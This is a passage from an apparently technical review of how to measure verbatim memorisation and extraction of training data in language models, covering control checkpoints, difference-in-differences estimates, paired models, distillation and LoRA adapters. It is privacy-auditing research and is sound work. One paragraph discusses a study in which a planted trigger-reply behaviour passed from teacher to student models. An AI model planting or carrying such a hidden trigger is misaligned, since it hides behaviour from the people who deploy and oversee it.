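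### What a single exposure does

Huang and colleagues also tested a single exposure directly. They took partly trained Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, put one new text into the first batch of further training, and continued for 200 steps. Every ten steps, they prompted the model with many excerpts of the text and recorded the longest correct continuation. With 128 texts per batch, the larger model got at most 12 tokens right on average, about 25 to 100 steps after the exposure. When the researchers shuffled the tokens of each text, the figure was about 5.

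The conditions favoured memorisation. The learning rate was about twice that in the original training, the batches were much smaller, and the score was the best result over many prompts. Even so, 12 tokens is far short of the 50 in a standard extraction test. It would be enough for a five-digit reference number, although a random number resembles the shuffled texts more than ordinary prose.

The shuffled texts also show how predictability affects memorisation over repeated exposures. Huang and colleagues trained a model with 160 million weights on the original and shuffled texts 40 times, and the 2.8-billion-weight model 20 times, starting from three different points in pretraining. The models generally memorised longer stretches of the original texts, except for the larger model at the middle starting point. The gap narrowed with more frequent repetition. If rare combinations of tokens made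 a text easier to retrieve, the models should have memorised longer stretches of the shuffled texts.

One possible reason is that a model can fill in the predictable tokens of an ordinary sentence without storing them. In a related experiment, Huang and colleagues found that a control model correctly predicted about a quarter of 2,000 tokens from memorised sequences, even though it had never trained on those sequences.

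In *Hubble*, a later paper, several membership inference methods did little better than chance on texts that appeared once in 500 billion tokens, with AUCs between 0.52 and 0.58. Biderman and colleagues cite its models as further support for the view that verbatim memorisation takes substantial repetition. But *Hubble* also found that one copy of a test question was enough to raise accuracy on three of its benchmarks when the training data was smaller. A single exposure can therefore have a measurable average effect over many questions, even if the effect is too small to detect for one text.

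In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) mixed the ordinary loss with a second loss that rewards very confident predictions. As they raised the weight of the second loss from 0 to 0.6, the loss on the ends of texts that occurred exactly once in the training data fell from 3.42 to 2.94. They don't give the corresponding figures for unseen texts, so the model may simply have become better at predicting text of that kind. Accuracy on unseen multiple-choice questions stayed level, but this doesn't rule out such an improvement, because loss can change without affecting accuracy. In another test, the perplexity gap between unseen and seen texts shrank from 5.70 to 0.58 as the weight rose to 1. They interpret this as stronger memorisation, but the gap should have grown if the training had helped only with seen texts.

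Zhang and Emami's finding that "frequent" sequences are easier to memorise has a similar problem. They measured how common the tokens in a sequence were, not how often the sequence itself occurred. A text made of common tokens would have a fairly low loss even if it were new to the model.

### Matching texts by predictability

If an auditor can't retrain the model, the next best option is to compare training texts with unseen texts that are equally easy to predict. Matching on length is necessary because a short suffix is easier to get right than a long one. Matching on compressibility accounts for repetition within a text. A program such as zlib can shrink a list like "Part 8, Part 9, Part 10" because the same characters recur, but it can't shrink random digits as much. Its result doesn't reflect how common a phrase like "rest and ibuprofen" is in clinics, because it uses only the text being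 compressed.

Perplexity under the model before fine-tuning covers that case. The auditor should calculate it for the suffix given the prefix, because the extraction test also gives the model the prefix and checks for the suffix. In the template cases, the suffix may contain a name that is very hard to guess on its own but easy once it appears in the prompt.

Such matching can understate memorisation, because predictable text is also easier to memorise. Suppose fine-tuning raises the extraction rate from 30% to 70% for predictable notes, and from 0% to 10% for unpredictable ones. An auditor who excludes the predictable notes to be safe will report the increase of 10 percentage points and miss the increase of 40. A statistical adjustment can also understate memorisation if it attributes everything that varies with perplexity to predictability.

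Measuring perplexity after fine-tuning is even worse. If training lowered the perplexity of the reference number from 10 to 1.05, the auditor would match it with text that was always that easy to predict, such as the end of a stock phrase. The model would complete both, so the comparison would not show the effect of training.

Adjusting for compressibility can also lose information. One common membership score divides a text's loss by its compressed size. In Wei and colleagues' results for their largest model, this score never did better than the plain loss. For test questions that appeared 16 times, its AUC was 0.78, compared with 0.86 for the plain loss. Their experiment needed the adjustment less because they chose the inserted texts at random, so seen and unseen texts were equally predictable on average. An auditor who can choose at random which texts go into the training data should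 do that instead of matching seen and unseen texts afterwards.

### The minimum check

The auditor should at least run the same extraction test on the model from before it was trained on the text, with the same prefix, suffix, decoding method and scoring rule. For a fine-tuned model, this is the checkpoint from which fine-tuning started. For a student, it is the student's own starting checkpoint, since testing the teacher doesn't show what the student could do before distillation. For a text in the pretraining data, it is a checkpoint from before the text or any near copy first appeared in training.

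If the model could already complete the note before fine-tuning, its success afterwards is not evidence that fine-tuning made it memorise the note. It may have memorised the note in pretraining, or the note may be predictable. If only the fine-tuned model can complete the note, something in the fine-tuning made the difference, but that could be a near copy or the general effect of training on clinical notes rather than the note itself. A control model can help to separate these explanations.

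The auditor should compare probabilities as well as passes and failures. In the earlier example of a suffix with one difficult token, raising that token's probability from 0.45 to 0.51 would turn a failure under greedy decoding into a pass, but the probability of sampling the whole suffix would rise only from 27.5% to about 31%. A rise from 1 in 100,000 to 77% for the clinic's reference number would be much stronger evidence, although a greedy test would show the same change from failure to pass.

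## Separating the effect of one text from the effect of further training

If the clinic's model completes the note only after fine-tuning, the cause could be the thousands of other notes in the fine-tuning data. To show that this note made the difference, an auditor has to work out how well the model would have predicted it if fine-tuned on the same data without that note.

### Counterfactual memorisation

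Counterfactual memorisation is a model's performance on a text *x* after training on it, minus the performance it would have had if the training data had left *x* out:

$$\tau_x = Y(x;1) - Y(x;0)$$

Here 1 means that the training data included *x*, and 0 means that it didn't. The performance *Y* is usually the log-probability that the model gives to the text, but it can also be a pass or fail in an extraction test. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, point out that the standard extraction test is a special case of this definition. Counting every extracted text as memorised assumes that *Y*(*x*;0) is zero, meaning that the model would not reproduce the text without training on it. This assumption is often wrong for short or predictable texts.

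Measuring the effect of one text requires comparing performance with and without training on it, and a single model provides only one of these. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) estimates both by training many models on random subsets of the data. For each text, it takes the average performance on it of the models that trained on it (the IN models) and subtracts the average for the models that didn't (the OUT models).

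Lesci and colleagues object that such an average describes a training recipe rather than a single model, since it covers many data orders and starting weights. A hospital about to release one model wants to know whether that model has stored a note, even if most other runs would have forgotten it. Biderman and colleagues make a similar point about tracing a model's behaviour to its training data. They complain that researchers often confuse questions about retraining on reshuffled data with questions about one actual run held fixed.

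Influence functions approximate, without retraining, how the weights would change if the text had been left out of training. The auditor then measures performance with the adjusted weights. But the approximation assumes a strictly convex loss and a fully converged model, and language models usually satisfy neither condition.

### Using untrained texts to estimate the missing term

The loss on the note will almost certainly fall during fine-tuning. Some of that fall comes from training drift, the change in a model's predictions from further training in general. Training on a thousand of the clinic's notes makes a model assign higher probability to "Advised" after the complaint and to digits after "Ref", so it also predicts the clinic's unseen notes better.

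Lesci and colleagues use unseen texts to estimate the drift, with a method from econometrics. Call the group of trained texts *G* and a group of held-out texts *H*, and write *b* for a checkpoint before training on *G* and *a* for one after. The quantity of interest is the average effect on the trained group:

$$\tau = E[Y_a(1)\mid G] - E[Y_a(0)\mid G]$$

The auditor can measure the first term directly, but nobody can observe the second, which is how well the model would have performed on the same texts if it had not been trained on them.

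The simplest solution is to assume that both groups are random draws from the same source. Their average performance without training would then be equal, so the held-out texts can stand in for the missing term. This gives the difference estimator, in which a bar marks an average over the group:

$$\hat\tau_{\text{diff}} = \bar Y_a(G) - \bar Y_a(H)$$

The comparison fails if the groups differed from the start. That can happen even with a standard validation set, for example when developers remove duplicates from the training data but not from the validation data.

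The difference-in-differences estimator allows the groups to start at different levels. It needs two weaker assumptions. Under parallel trends, both groups would have changed by the same average amount without training on *G*:

$$E[Y_a(0)-Y_b(0)\mid G] = E[Y_a(0)-Y_b(0)\mid H]$$

Moving one term to the other side gives an expression for the missing quantity:

$$E[Y_a(0)\mid G] = E[Y_b(0)\mid G] + E[Y_a(0)-Y_b(0)\mid H]$$

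Under no anticipation, training on a text has no effect before it happens, so $E[Y_b(0)\mid G]$ is simply the trained group's measured performance at the earlier checkpoint. Substituting both into the definition of τ gives

$$\hat\tau_{\text{did}} = \left[\bar Y_a(G)-\bar Y_b(G)\right] - \left[\bar Y_a(H)-\bar Y_b(H)\right]$$

This estimator is also often more precise. If a text's scores before and after training have correlation ρ, and all scores have the same variance, then this estimator's variance is 2(1 − ρ) times that of the difference estimator. With a correlation of 0.9, it is a fifth as large, because subtracting the earlier score removes much of the variation in difficulty between texts.

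This invented case has two groups of clinic notes, matched on perplexity before fine-tuning. The figures are average log-probabilities in nats (natural-log units) per token, so values closer to zero are better.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained notes | −3.2 | −1.1 | +2.1 |
| Matched untrained notes | −3.3 | −2.6 | +0.7 |
| Difference | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

An auditor who looked only at the trained notes would report an improvement of 2.1 nats, a third of which is drift. The difference estimator gives 1.5, which includes the 0.1 by which the trained notes were easier to begin with. Difference-in-differences gives 1.4. Training on these notes therefore made their tokens about four times as probable ($e^{1.4} \approx 4.1$) as they would have been after the same fine-tuning without the notes.

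### When the trends are not parallel

In pretraining, developers usually shuffle one huge dataset, so a random held-out sample is a good comparison. A good comparison is harder to find in fine-tuning because the dataset is narrow. The clinic may also have trained on every note it had, in which case the auditor would have to find comparison texts elsewhere.

If those texts come from a different domain, they miss most of the drift. Suppose the auditor uses news articles, and fine-tuning on notes makes the model 0.1 nats worse at predicting them. The estimate rises from 1.4 to 2.2, and all of the extra 0.8 is error. A difference in format can cause a smaller error of the same kind. For example, learning this clinic's abbreviations would not help the model predict notes from another clinic that writes in full sentences.

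Difficulty matters because hard texts have more room to improve. If fine-tuning cuts the loss on every unseen note by a fifth, a note that starts at 3.2 nats improves by 0.64 and one that starts at 1.0 improves by 0.20. Comparing hard notes that were in the training data with easy notes that were not would then overstate memorisation by 0.44 nats.

If the training data contain near copies of the untrained notes, the estimate of memorisation will be too low. Those notes improve partly because the model has in effect trained on them, so subtracting their improvement hides some real memorisation. An unnoticed earlier copy of a trained note also lowers the estimate, because its effect is already in the "before" score.

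An auditor with several checkpoints can compare the two groups over a stretch of training before the model trains on either. If they diverge during that stretch, they would probably have diverged later anyway. Holding out a random tenth of the notes before fine-tuning starts is better still, because it makes the trends parallel on average.

Lesci and colleagues applied the method to pretraining, using 14,300 training sequences, 2,000 validation sequences and 96 checkpoints of each Pythia model they studied. The effect of training on a sequence was larger and lasted longer in bigger models. By the end of the first pass, they could no longer detect the effect for many parts of the data, and it was strongest for the data that came last. An earlier Pythia study had found that data order made no difference to memorisation, and Biderman and colleagues credit the refined method with overturning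 that result. The method assumes a single pass through the data. Fine-tuning often takes several, so the auditor can use the starting checkpoint as "before" and the final one as "after" to estimate the combined effect of all the epochs.

### Why the estimate applies to groups

The gain can vary widely between trained notes even when the average is 1.4 nats. In the invented case, half the notes could have gained 2.4 and the other half 0.4. With the drift of 0.7 added, the first half would end at −0.1 nats per token, where the model gives a typical token a probability of about 0.90. The other half would end at −2.1, or about 0.12. The clinic would then have a serious problem with half its notes and hardly any with the rest.

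The auditor also can't isolate the effect of training on one note by subtracting the average drift from that note's improvement. If unseen notes improved by anything from 0.1 to 1.3 nats, and a trained note improved by 2.1, its presence in the data may account for 2.0 nats of that or only 0.8. The parallel trends assumption applies to averages and doesn't limit how far a single note can depart from them. To make a claim about a single text, the auditor needs a second model that didn't train on it.

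### Paired models

Huang and colleagues built such pairs by continuing the pretraining of Pythia checkpoints. The control and treatment models in a pair start from the same checkpoint and train on the same data in the same order, except that new texts replace some of the treatment model's original sequences at regular intervals. The new texts were 256-token passages published after Pythia's data collection had ended, and the researchers checked that each shared fewer than 50 consecutive characters with that data. In their repeated-exposure experiments, each run contained four to ten such passages, which made up less than 0.04% of its training data.

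The two runs also need the same optimiser state. The optimiser is the procedure that updates the weights, and the usual kind keeps running averages of recent gradients, which affect the size and direction of each update. If these averages started empty, the first few batches would have too large an effect. Huang and colleagues therefore went back to an earlier checkpoint, trained with a fresh optimiser until they reached the chosen starting point, and kept the resulting optimiser state. They didn't do this in their single-exposure experiments, where the new text was in the first batch, which is another reason to think these experiments overstate the effect of a single exposure in ordinary pretraining.

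For the clinic, the treatment model is the one it fine-tuned, and the control model comes from repeating the run with another note in place of the one under test. Replacing the note is better than deleting it, because a deletion moves every later note up one place and changes the batches. The replacement should not be a near copy of the original note. If the treatment model gives the reference number a probability of 0.77 and the control model gives it 1 in 100,000, the auditor can estimate the note's effect in this run without assuming anything about trends.

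Huang and colleagues call their control models approximate counterfactuals, partly because two runs on identical data can differ slightly, as graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order. Training the control model twice shows how large these differences are. Because the control model and the model trained on the text differ so little, researchers can also swap internal states between them for internal tests.

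The auditor has to compare the two models at the same training step. In the single-exposure experiments, recall was best about 25 to 100 steps after the exposure, so a treatment model at step 50 and a control model at step 200 would differ for reasons besides the text. In fine-tuning, developers often stop each run when its validation loss is lowest, so the two runs may stop at different steps.

A single pair also reflects a single random seed, which sets the data order and the starting weights of any new components, such as an adapter. To address this, researchers can train several pairs, using a different seed for each pair but the same seed for both models within it. In this invented example, the scores are log-probabilities per token on one note.

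| Seed | Treatment model | Control model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −2.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | −1.3 | −2.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | −1.2 | −2.5 | 1.3 |

The difference is stable within pairs. If the auditor had compared models with different seeds, the result could have been anything from 1.1 to 1.7. The number of pairs needed depends on the size of the effect. Three would be enough to detect a jump from 1 in 100,000 to 0.77, but not a change of a tenth of a nat.

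Training a separate control model for each of 2,000 notes would be too expensive. The clinic could instead split the notes randomly into two halves and fine-tune a model on each, so that each model is a control for the notes it didn't train on. But the two models differ in all 2,000 notes, so a single split can't separate one note's effect from the effects of the others. Repeating the split many times averages out the effects of the other notes, but this again produces IN and OUT models, so the result is an estimate for the training recipe.

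### Two sources of exposure in distillation

A distilled model needs more than one control model, because the auditor has to vary the teacher's and the student's exposure to the note separately. This takes four students. The exposed teacher has trained on the note. Its control model, the unexposed teacher, starts from the same checkpoint and has the same fine-tuning except for the note. All four students start from the same weights and train with the same seed.

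The values below are invented. They are average log-probabilities per digit for a group of reference numbers, after soft distillation with some ordinary cross-entropy mixed in. Random guessing gives −2.3.

| | Student's data without the notes | Student's data with the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Unexposed teacher | −2.3 | −1.6 |
| Exposed teacher | −2.2 | −0.9 |

The student in the bottom right predicts the digits far better than chance, but that alone doesn't show that it inherited anything from its teacher. The student above it trained on the same notes, with a teacher that had never seen them, and reached −1.6, so the teacher's exposure added 0.7 nats per digit. In the left-hand column it added only 0.1, so in this example the teacher passes the numbers on almost entirely through its predictions on the notes. Removing the notes from the student's data would prevent nearly all of the leak.

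Many distillation studies instead compare the student with a directly trained baseline. Suppose the baseline scores −0.6 on the same notes and the student of the exposed teacher scores −0.9. Distillation protected the notes in the sense that direct training would have stored more. But the student still inherited something from the teacher's exposure, because with an unexposed teacher it would have scored −1.6. An auditor who used only the directly trained baseline might miss this. That baseline has no teacher, so the comparison mixes the effect of the teacher's exposure with every other effect of being distilled.

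This can also make inheritance look larger than it is. Suppose the exposed teacher and its student both reproduce 100 notes that the baseline doesn't. A common definition counts all 100 as inherited memorisation. But if the student of an unexposed teacher also reproduces 40 of them, the teacher's exposure can explain at most 60. The student may have learned the other 40 from its own data because having a teacher made training easier.

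Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, found signs of such an effect with a planted behaviour, a fixed reply to a rare string. They trained some students on a teacher's replies to ordinary prompts and others on human-written replies, and included the same planted examples for both groups. In one model family, only the students trained on the teacher's replies learned the behaviour. The researchers suggest that a student finds its teacher's style easier to fit, which leaves it more capacity for the few unusual examples. But the teacher had the planted behaviour too, so its ordinary replies may have carried some trace of it. Ruling that out would require testing students of a teacher never trained on the planted behaviour.

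Sumit and colleagues also trained three students from each of several teachers. In one setting, students of the same teacher differed from each other more than the teachers did. One student per teacher is therefore too few, but extra students can't replace extra pairs of teachers, because all students of one teacher share any quirks that came from it.

Hard distillation complicates the table because an exposed teacher may write the reference number into the student's training data. The left-hand column measures everything the student got from the teacher if the auditor keeps such text, but only what the student got through the teacher's other text if the auditor filters it out.

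### Experiments with exposed and unexposed teachers

Kalal, Parry and MacAvaney (2024), in *Training on the Test Model*, made this comparison with models that rank search results. They trained two teachers in the same way, except that one was also trained on the test data, and distilled each into students of the same design, which were never given that data. On a collection of medical queries about COVID-19, students of the teacher trained on the test data scored higher for their top ten results than students of the other teacher, at 0.657 compared with 0.606 under one distillation loss and 0.718 compared with 0.604 under another.

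They also checked whether the gain was specific to the data the teacher was exposed to. On the COVID-19 queries it largely was, since teachers exposed to other test collections raised the score only to 0.612 and 0.623. On a set of web queries from 2019 it wasn't, since exposing the teacher to that set raised the students' score from 0.704 to 0.707, while exposing it to either of two other sets raised the score to 0.717. Without these comparisons, the small gain on the 2019 set would have looked like an effect of leaked test data, but extra training examples of almost any kind seem to have helped at least as much.

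*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared student language models whose teacher had trained on the questions in GPQA, a science benchmark, with students whose teacher hadn't. The students themselves trained only on unrelated text from their teacher.

| Student's training text | Before distillation | Unexposed teacher | Exposed teacher |
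|---|---|---|---|
| Number sequences | 26.26% | 28.28% | 29.80% |
| Answers to general questions | 26.26% | 26.26% | 31.31% |

With number sequences, more than half of the apparent gain also occurred with the unexposed teacher. The remaining gap of 1.5 points is only three of the test's 198 questions, and most of the experiments used a single seed. The gap of ten questions with ordinary answers is more convincing. However, the unexposed teacher skipped the benchmark training and did not train on other science questions in its place, so some of that gap may come from general practice with such questions. Mansurov and colleagues found larger gaps on a second benchmark, but the teacher for that benchmark had trained on separate practice questions, so those gains can't come from memorised test items.

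An experiment on random data may not need an unexposed teacher for comparison. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained a GPT-2 classifier to assign 6,000 random number sequences to 1,000 classes chosen at random. They then trained students on the teacher's soft labels for some of the sequences and tested them on the rest. Students that saw 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences classified 21%, 52% and 65% of the unseen ones correctly. A teacher that had never seen the pairings could not have helped, so its students would have scored at chance, which is 0.1%. This is strong evidence that soft labels on some memorised items can reveal others. But the result may not carry over to a language model that predicts a reference number one digit at a time, because each soft label here covered all 1,000 classes at once.

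Memorisation tests on real text need an unexposed control. In *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) trained teachers on one random half of a set of instructions and answers, and students on the other half. For 11.35% of the teacher's texts, student and teacher reproduced the same number of tokens. They interpret this as memorisation passed on by the teacher, but they had no control student whose teacher hadn't trained on those texts. The overlap was greatest for classification and for questions about a supplied passage, where the prompt often contains the answer or narrows it to a few options, so such a student might have reproduced just as much.

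Borkar and colleagues compared two students of an exposed teacher. The first student memorised 706 texts. After the researchers removed those texts from the distillation data, a new student memorised four texts. This comparison corresponds to the bottom row of the two-by-two table. It shows how much the student's own data mattered, but not how much the teacher's exposure added.

Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues came closest to the full design in *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (2023). They trained many teachers on random subsets of the data, distilled each one using separate data, and tested whether the students' predictions showed which texts their teacher had seen. This corresponds to the left-hand column of the table, with many models per cell. Their datasets included Wikipedia text, for which they used a small model with the GPT-2 architecture. On every dataset, many examples were nearly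 as easy to detect through the student as through the teacher. But they measured membership inference, which can succeed on text that no student would output.

In further experiments on images, Jagielski and colleagues varied the student's data while the teacher trained on other data, which corresponds to the top row. They also gave the teacher and student identical datasets, so each example was in both or in neither. This compares the bottom-right cell with the top-left one, so it can't separate the two sources. None of these studies measured verbatim recall in the right-hand column, where both students train on the text but only one student's teacher did.

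## What extraction tests find in fine-tuned models

Fine-tuned models reproduce some of their fine-tuning data word for word, often after only a few epochs. Published rates range from nearly zero to almost 90%. Much of that variation comes from how many times the models were trained on each text and how researchers prompted them. Few of the studies have all the controls needed to attribute a match to training on a particular text.

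### Memorisation and validation loss

Developers often stop fine-tuning when the loss on held-out validation data is lowest, but Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, found that models can memorise many training samples before then. They fine-tuned Pythia, Llama and Mistral models with 1.4 to 70 billion weights for up to eight epochs on up to 5,000 samples, including film reviews, news summaries and biomedical questions. After each epoch, they gave the model 12, 16 or 20 tokens of a training sample and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 20 exactly. Pythia 1.4B and 12B learned to complete many samples in the epochs before validation perplexity reached its minimum.

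Without any countermeasure, Pythia 2.8B completed 12.2% of the samples, Pythia 12B 21.8% and Llama 3 70B 25.7%. These are averages over ten runs and several kinds of data.

Validation loss is a poor way to detect memorisation because it keeps falling as long as the model is still learning the clinic's general style. It hardly changes if the model is also storing reference numbers from the training notes.

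Task accuracy can be an even worse indicator of memorisation. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems with a LoRA adapter. Accuracy on test problems was almost the same after three epochs (75.6%) as after ten (76.4%), but the AUC of a membership inference attack based on the model's loss rose from 0.585 to 0.722. They ran no extraction test, so this is evidence that the model carried a stronger trace of its training data, not that it could recite it.

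Slack and Al Moubayed found less memorisation when they chose the checkpoint with the best task accuracy than when they chose the one with the best validation perplexity. If accuracy stays level for several epochs, the earliest of the equally accurate checkpoints has probably memorised the least. Choosing by accuracy gives no protection against memorisation if the developer keeps the last of them.

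Slack and Al Moubayed propose a more direct warning sign. They measured the share of four-, five- and six-token runs in the true suffix that also appeared, in any order, in the model's output. Samples that the model went on to complete exactly in the next epoch usually scored well above samples that it never completed. Stopping training once the average score passed 20 out of 100 reduced the rate for Pythia 12B from 21.8% to 9.8%, but also lowered task performance by about eight points.

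This is useful in practice, but a model that already gets 18 of 20 tokens right is bound to be closer to an exact match than one that gets three. Like other overlap scores, this one can't separate memorisation from predictability. The comparison group doesn't help, because it consists of samples that the researchers also trained on but the model never completed.

### What a 20-token suffix can prove

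Twenty tokens is less than half the usual suffix length and shorter than the 25-token overlaps that Nasr and colleagues found between unrelated texts. To see when this matters, suppose a model's top guess is right for a fixed share of tokens, independently at each position.

| Share of tokens guessed correctly | Chance of a full 20-token match | Chance of a full 50-token match |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 in 27,000 | 1 in 120 billion |
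| 90% | 12% | 0.5% |

If the model guesses about 60% of tokens correctly in ordinary prose, guessing can't explain rates of 12% to 26%. But it could explain all of Pythia 2.8B's 12.2% if the text is so formulaic that the model guesses 90% of tokens correctly. Real errors also tend to cluster, which makes a full match more likely than the table suggests.

The answer therefore depends on how much of the data was formulaic, and some of it clearly was. Slack and Al Moubayed found the most memorisation in medical text, questions and names, and suggest that this is because such text is templated and repetitive. In the experiments that included task instructions, every sample in a dataset could carry the same instruction. Eight epochs of 5,000 samples would then train the model on that wording 40,000 times, and part of any suffix that overlapped with it would be trivial to reproduce.

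Other matches are hard to explain as guesses. Given the first ten tokens, one model completed a sentence about gentamicin and polymyxin B in rats with "self-filling blind loops". But the sentence appears to come from a published medical abstract, and the Pythia models' pretraining data included PubMed abstracts, so the model could have learned it before fine-tuning.

The study controls the number of epochs but not near copies within the datasets. It does not report extraction rates for the models before fine-tuning, which would have controlled for predictability, or for the held-out samples, which would have controlled for training drift.

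Some indirect evidence suggests that predictability isn't the main explanation. In another experiment, the researchers added a penalty to the training loss that applied only when the fine-tuned model gave a short run of tokens a much higher probability than the original model did. Text that the original model could already complete would largely have escaped the penalty. Yet the rate for Pythia 12B fell from 21.8% to 6.5%, and the rates for the other models fell similarly. Most of the matches therefore seem to depend on something fine-tuning added. That could still include drift, since the penalty also discourages the model from becoming more confident about stock phrases in general.

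### Code models before and after fine-tuning

Salerno and colleagues tested their models before fine-tuning. They trained three sizes of StarCoder2 on Java files for three epochs and grouped 300-token samples by how many exact copies the files contained. The table gives the share of 50-token suffixes that the smallest and largest models completed from a 100-token prefix. Each row covers 1,000 samples.

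| Copies in the data | Exposures over three epochs | 3B before | 3B after | 15B before | 15B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.4% | 4.9% | 2.3% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 6 | 6.5% | 23.7% | 7.5% | 35.2% |
| 3 | 9 | 12.2% | 45.1% | 12.7% | 54.4% |
| More than 3 | 12 or more | 26.3% | 63.1% | 30.0% | 60.9% |

In the bottom row, the original models could already complete more than a quarter of the samples. The researchers were surprised that the models could complete any, because they had used a dataset with near-duplicates of StarCoder2's pretraining files removed. Licence text, which is much the same in thousands of projects, seems to explain the result. Two of the researchers sorted most of the three-copy samples by hand, and 107 of the 120 that the original 3B model could complete were licences.

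If we exclude licences from their counts, the original 3B model completed 13 of 633 samples (2%), and the fine-tuned model completed 215 (34%). Predictable text can't explain much of that increase.

Extraction rates rise steeply with the number of copies, but so do the rates before fine-tuning, because the most copied code is also the most standard. The increase from before to after fine-tuning is therefore a better measure of the effect of exposure. For the 3B model, this increase grows from 2.5 percentage points for samples with a single copy to 36.8 for those with more than three. These groups are approximate, since a licence with a different year could count as a new text.

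Salerno and colleagues conclude that smaller models leak more of their fine-tuning data, and advise developers to prefer larger ones. Their figures support this only for samples with more than three copies. For the rest, fine-tuning increased leakage more in the 15B model than in the 3B model. Even for the most copied samples, the 15B model completed 88.8% when given a 250-token prefix, compared with 81.5% for the 3B model. It would be unwise to choose a larger model for privacy on this evidence.

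The study has no control for drift, such as comparable Java files that the models never trained on, tested before and after fine-tuning. The nearest substitute is a test on code from the pretraining data, where the 15B model's extraction rate fell from 45.5% to 15.5%. So fine-tuning didn't make Java in general easier for the model to reproduce, though the model had memorised many of those files, and forgetting them could hide some drift.

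An increase in extraction after fine-tuning also doesn't prove that fine-tuning stored the text. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on Haruki Murakami's books began to reproduce passages by other authors, presumably from pretraining. Removing pretraining files from the fine-tuning data, as in the StarCoder2 study, makes a pretraining source less likely but doesn't rule it out for text as common as a licence.

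### Do adapters memorise less?

Most of the models in these two studies had all their weights updated, whereas many developers train only an adapter. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, concluded that LoRA adapters are highly resistant to extraction. They trained four sizes of GPT-2 on scientific papers for ten epochs, with up to 20 copies of each text in the data. They sampled 1,000 outputs from each model, using only a start-of-text marker as the prompt, and ran a plagiarism detector on them. With full fine-tuning and 20 copies, the detector flagged more than half the outputs as paraphrases of training text. With LoRA, it flagged almost none, regardless of model size or number of copies.

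Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, got a very different result after fine-tuning Llama 2 7B with a much smaller adapter on about 3,000 sentences from medical case reports, one of them repeated 16 times. The adapter had rank 1 and changed a single type of attention matrix, so it had about 262,000 trainable parameters, or 0.004% of the model's size. Given the first half of the repeated sentence, the model produced the second half exactly: "occurring when metoclopramide was coadministered with sertraline or venlafaxine".

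The prompts explain a good deal of the difference. Savine supplied half the sentence, while Wang and Li supplied none of the training text. Suppose the clinic's model has stored a note perfectly but would produce the note's first ten tokens unprompted only once in a million attempts. A thousand unprompted outputs will almost certainly miss the note, but an attacker who supplies those tokens can extract it every time. Exposure doesn't explain the difference, because Wang and Li's models saw the most repeated texts 200 times, probably more often than Savine's model saw its sentence.

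Extraction results also depend on the decoding method. Savine's model completed the sentence at a sampling temperature of 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding, but at 0.5 and 1.0 it wrote something plausible but different after a few words. Wang and Li sampled at 0.8. They also measured the share of the model's output that resembled training text, whereas Savine measured how much of one chosen text the model reproduced.

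Savine's example is one sentence, and the medical report it comes from may have been in Llama 2's pretraining data. The original model had a perplexity of 5.1 on the whole sentence, which suggests that the model had not memorised it, but there is no completion by the original model to confirm this. So the example shows that a tiny adapter can be enough to make a model reproduce a text, but not how often this happens.

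Wang and Li control better for pretraining exposure, at least for GPT-2, because the papers in their dataset appeared years after the model did. They also measured how similar the original model's outputs were to the training texts, which gives a baseline for how predictable those texts are. They didn't compare the outputs with similar papers that the models hadn't trained on, so drift could account for some of the similarity after full fine-tuning. Drift is less likely to explain the near-perfect copies that appeared when texts occurred five or more times in the training data.

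Another problem is that full fine-tuning may simply have trained the models harder. Wang and Li used the same learning rate for both methods, although adapters usually need a higher one. In one comparison, Ruan and colleagues used rates 10 and 100 times as high for LoRA as for full fine-tuning. The fully fine-tuned GPT-2 models also did best on the task. A fairer test would compare models that fit the task equally well. According to Wang and Li, Mireshghallah and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2022, using models with the same perplexity, and found that training only the output layer caused the most memorisation. Wang and Li found almost none when they trained the output layer and the last two layers, but they used a different measure.

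Small details of the training set-up can affect memorisation as much as the choice of method. In *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026), joining short examples into sequences of up to 2,048 tokens reduced memorisation under LoRA so much that too little remained to study. This may be because, with a batch size of one, joining examples means far fewer updates per epoch.

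### Which parts of an adapter matter

Savine also compared adapters on different attention matrices, using membership inference instead of extraction. The query and key matrices determine attention's relevance scores, while the value and output matrices determine what attention adds to the residual stream. After three epochs of training with rank-1 adapters, the attack's AUC was 0.68 for the query matrices alone and for the key matrices alone, 0.77 for the output matrices and 0.80 for the value matrices.

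This may not be evidence of where a model stores text, because the same matrices also help most when developers adapt a model to an ordinary task, as Savine points out. They may just be better places to learn anything. Savine also didn't put adapters on the feedforward layers. The comparison itself is sound. The attack accounts for how predictable each text is by dividing its probability under the original model by its probability under the fine-tuned one. It then scores the result against unseen sentences from the same dataset to account for average drift.

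Higher ranks made the attack more successful up to a rank of about 50, then it stopped improving. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026), which deliberately uses adapters to store documents, likewise found that their capacity grows with rank but is finite.

Some kinds of text fit into that capacity more easily than others. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes a test on Gemma 3 1B with canaries of varying randomness, each repeated ten times. With full fine-tuning, the model memorised even completely random canaries well enough to reach the audit's maximum score. Adapters with very low rank were more likely to memorise text that the original model might have written, and adapters with higher rank could memorise more random text. The test again used membership inference, but its results fit Savine's, since the recited sentence was ordinary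 medical prose. They also suggest that a low-rank adapter would protect the clinic's random reference numbers better than the wording around them.

### How many exposures a random code needs

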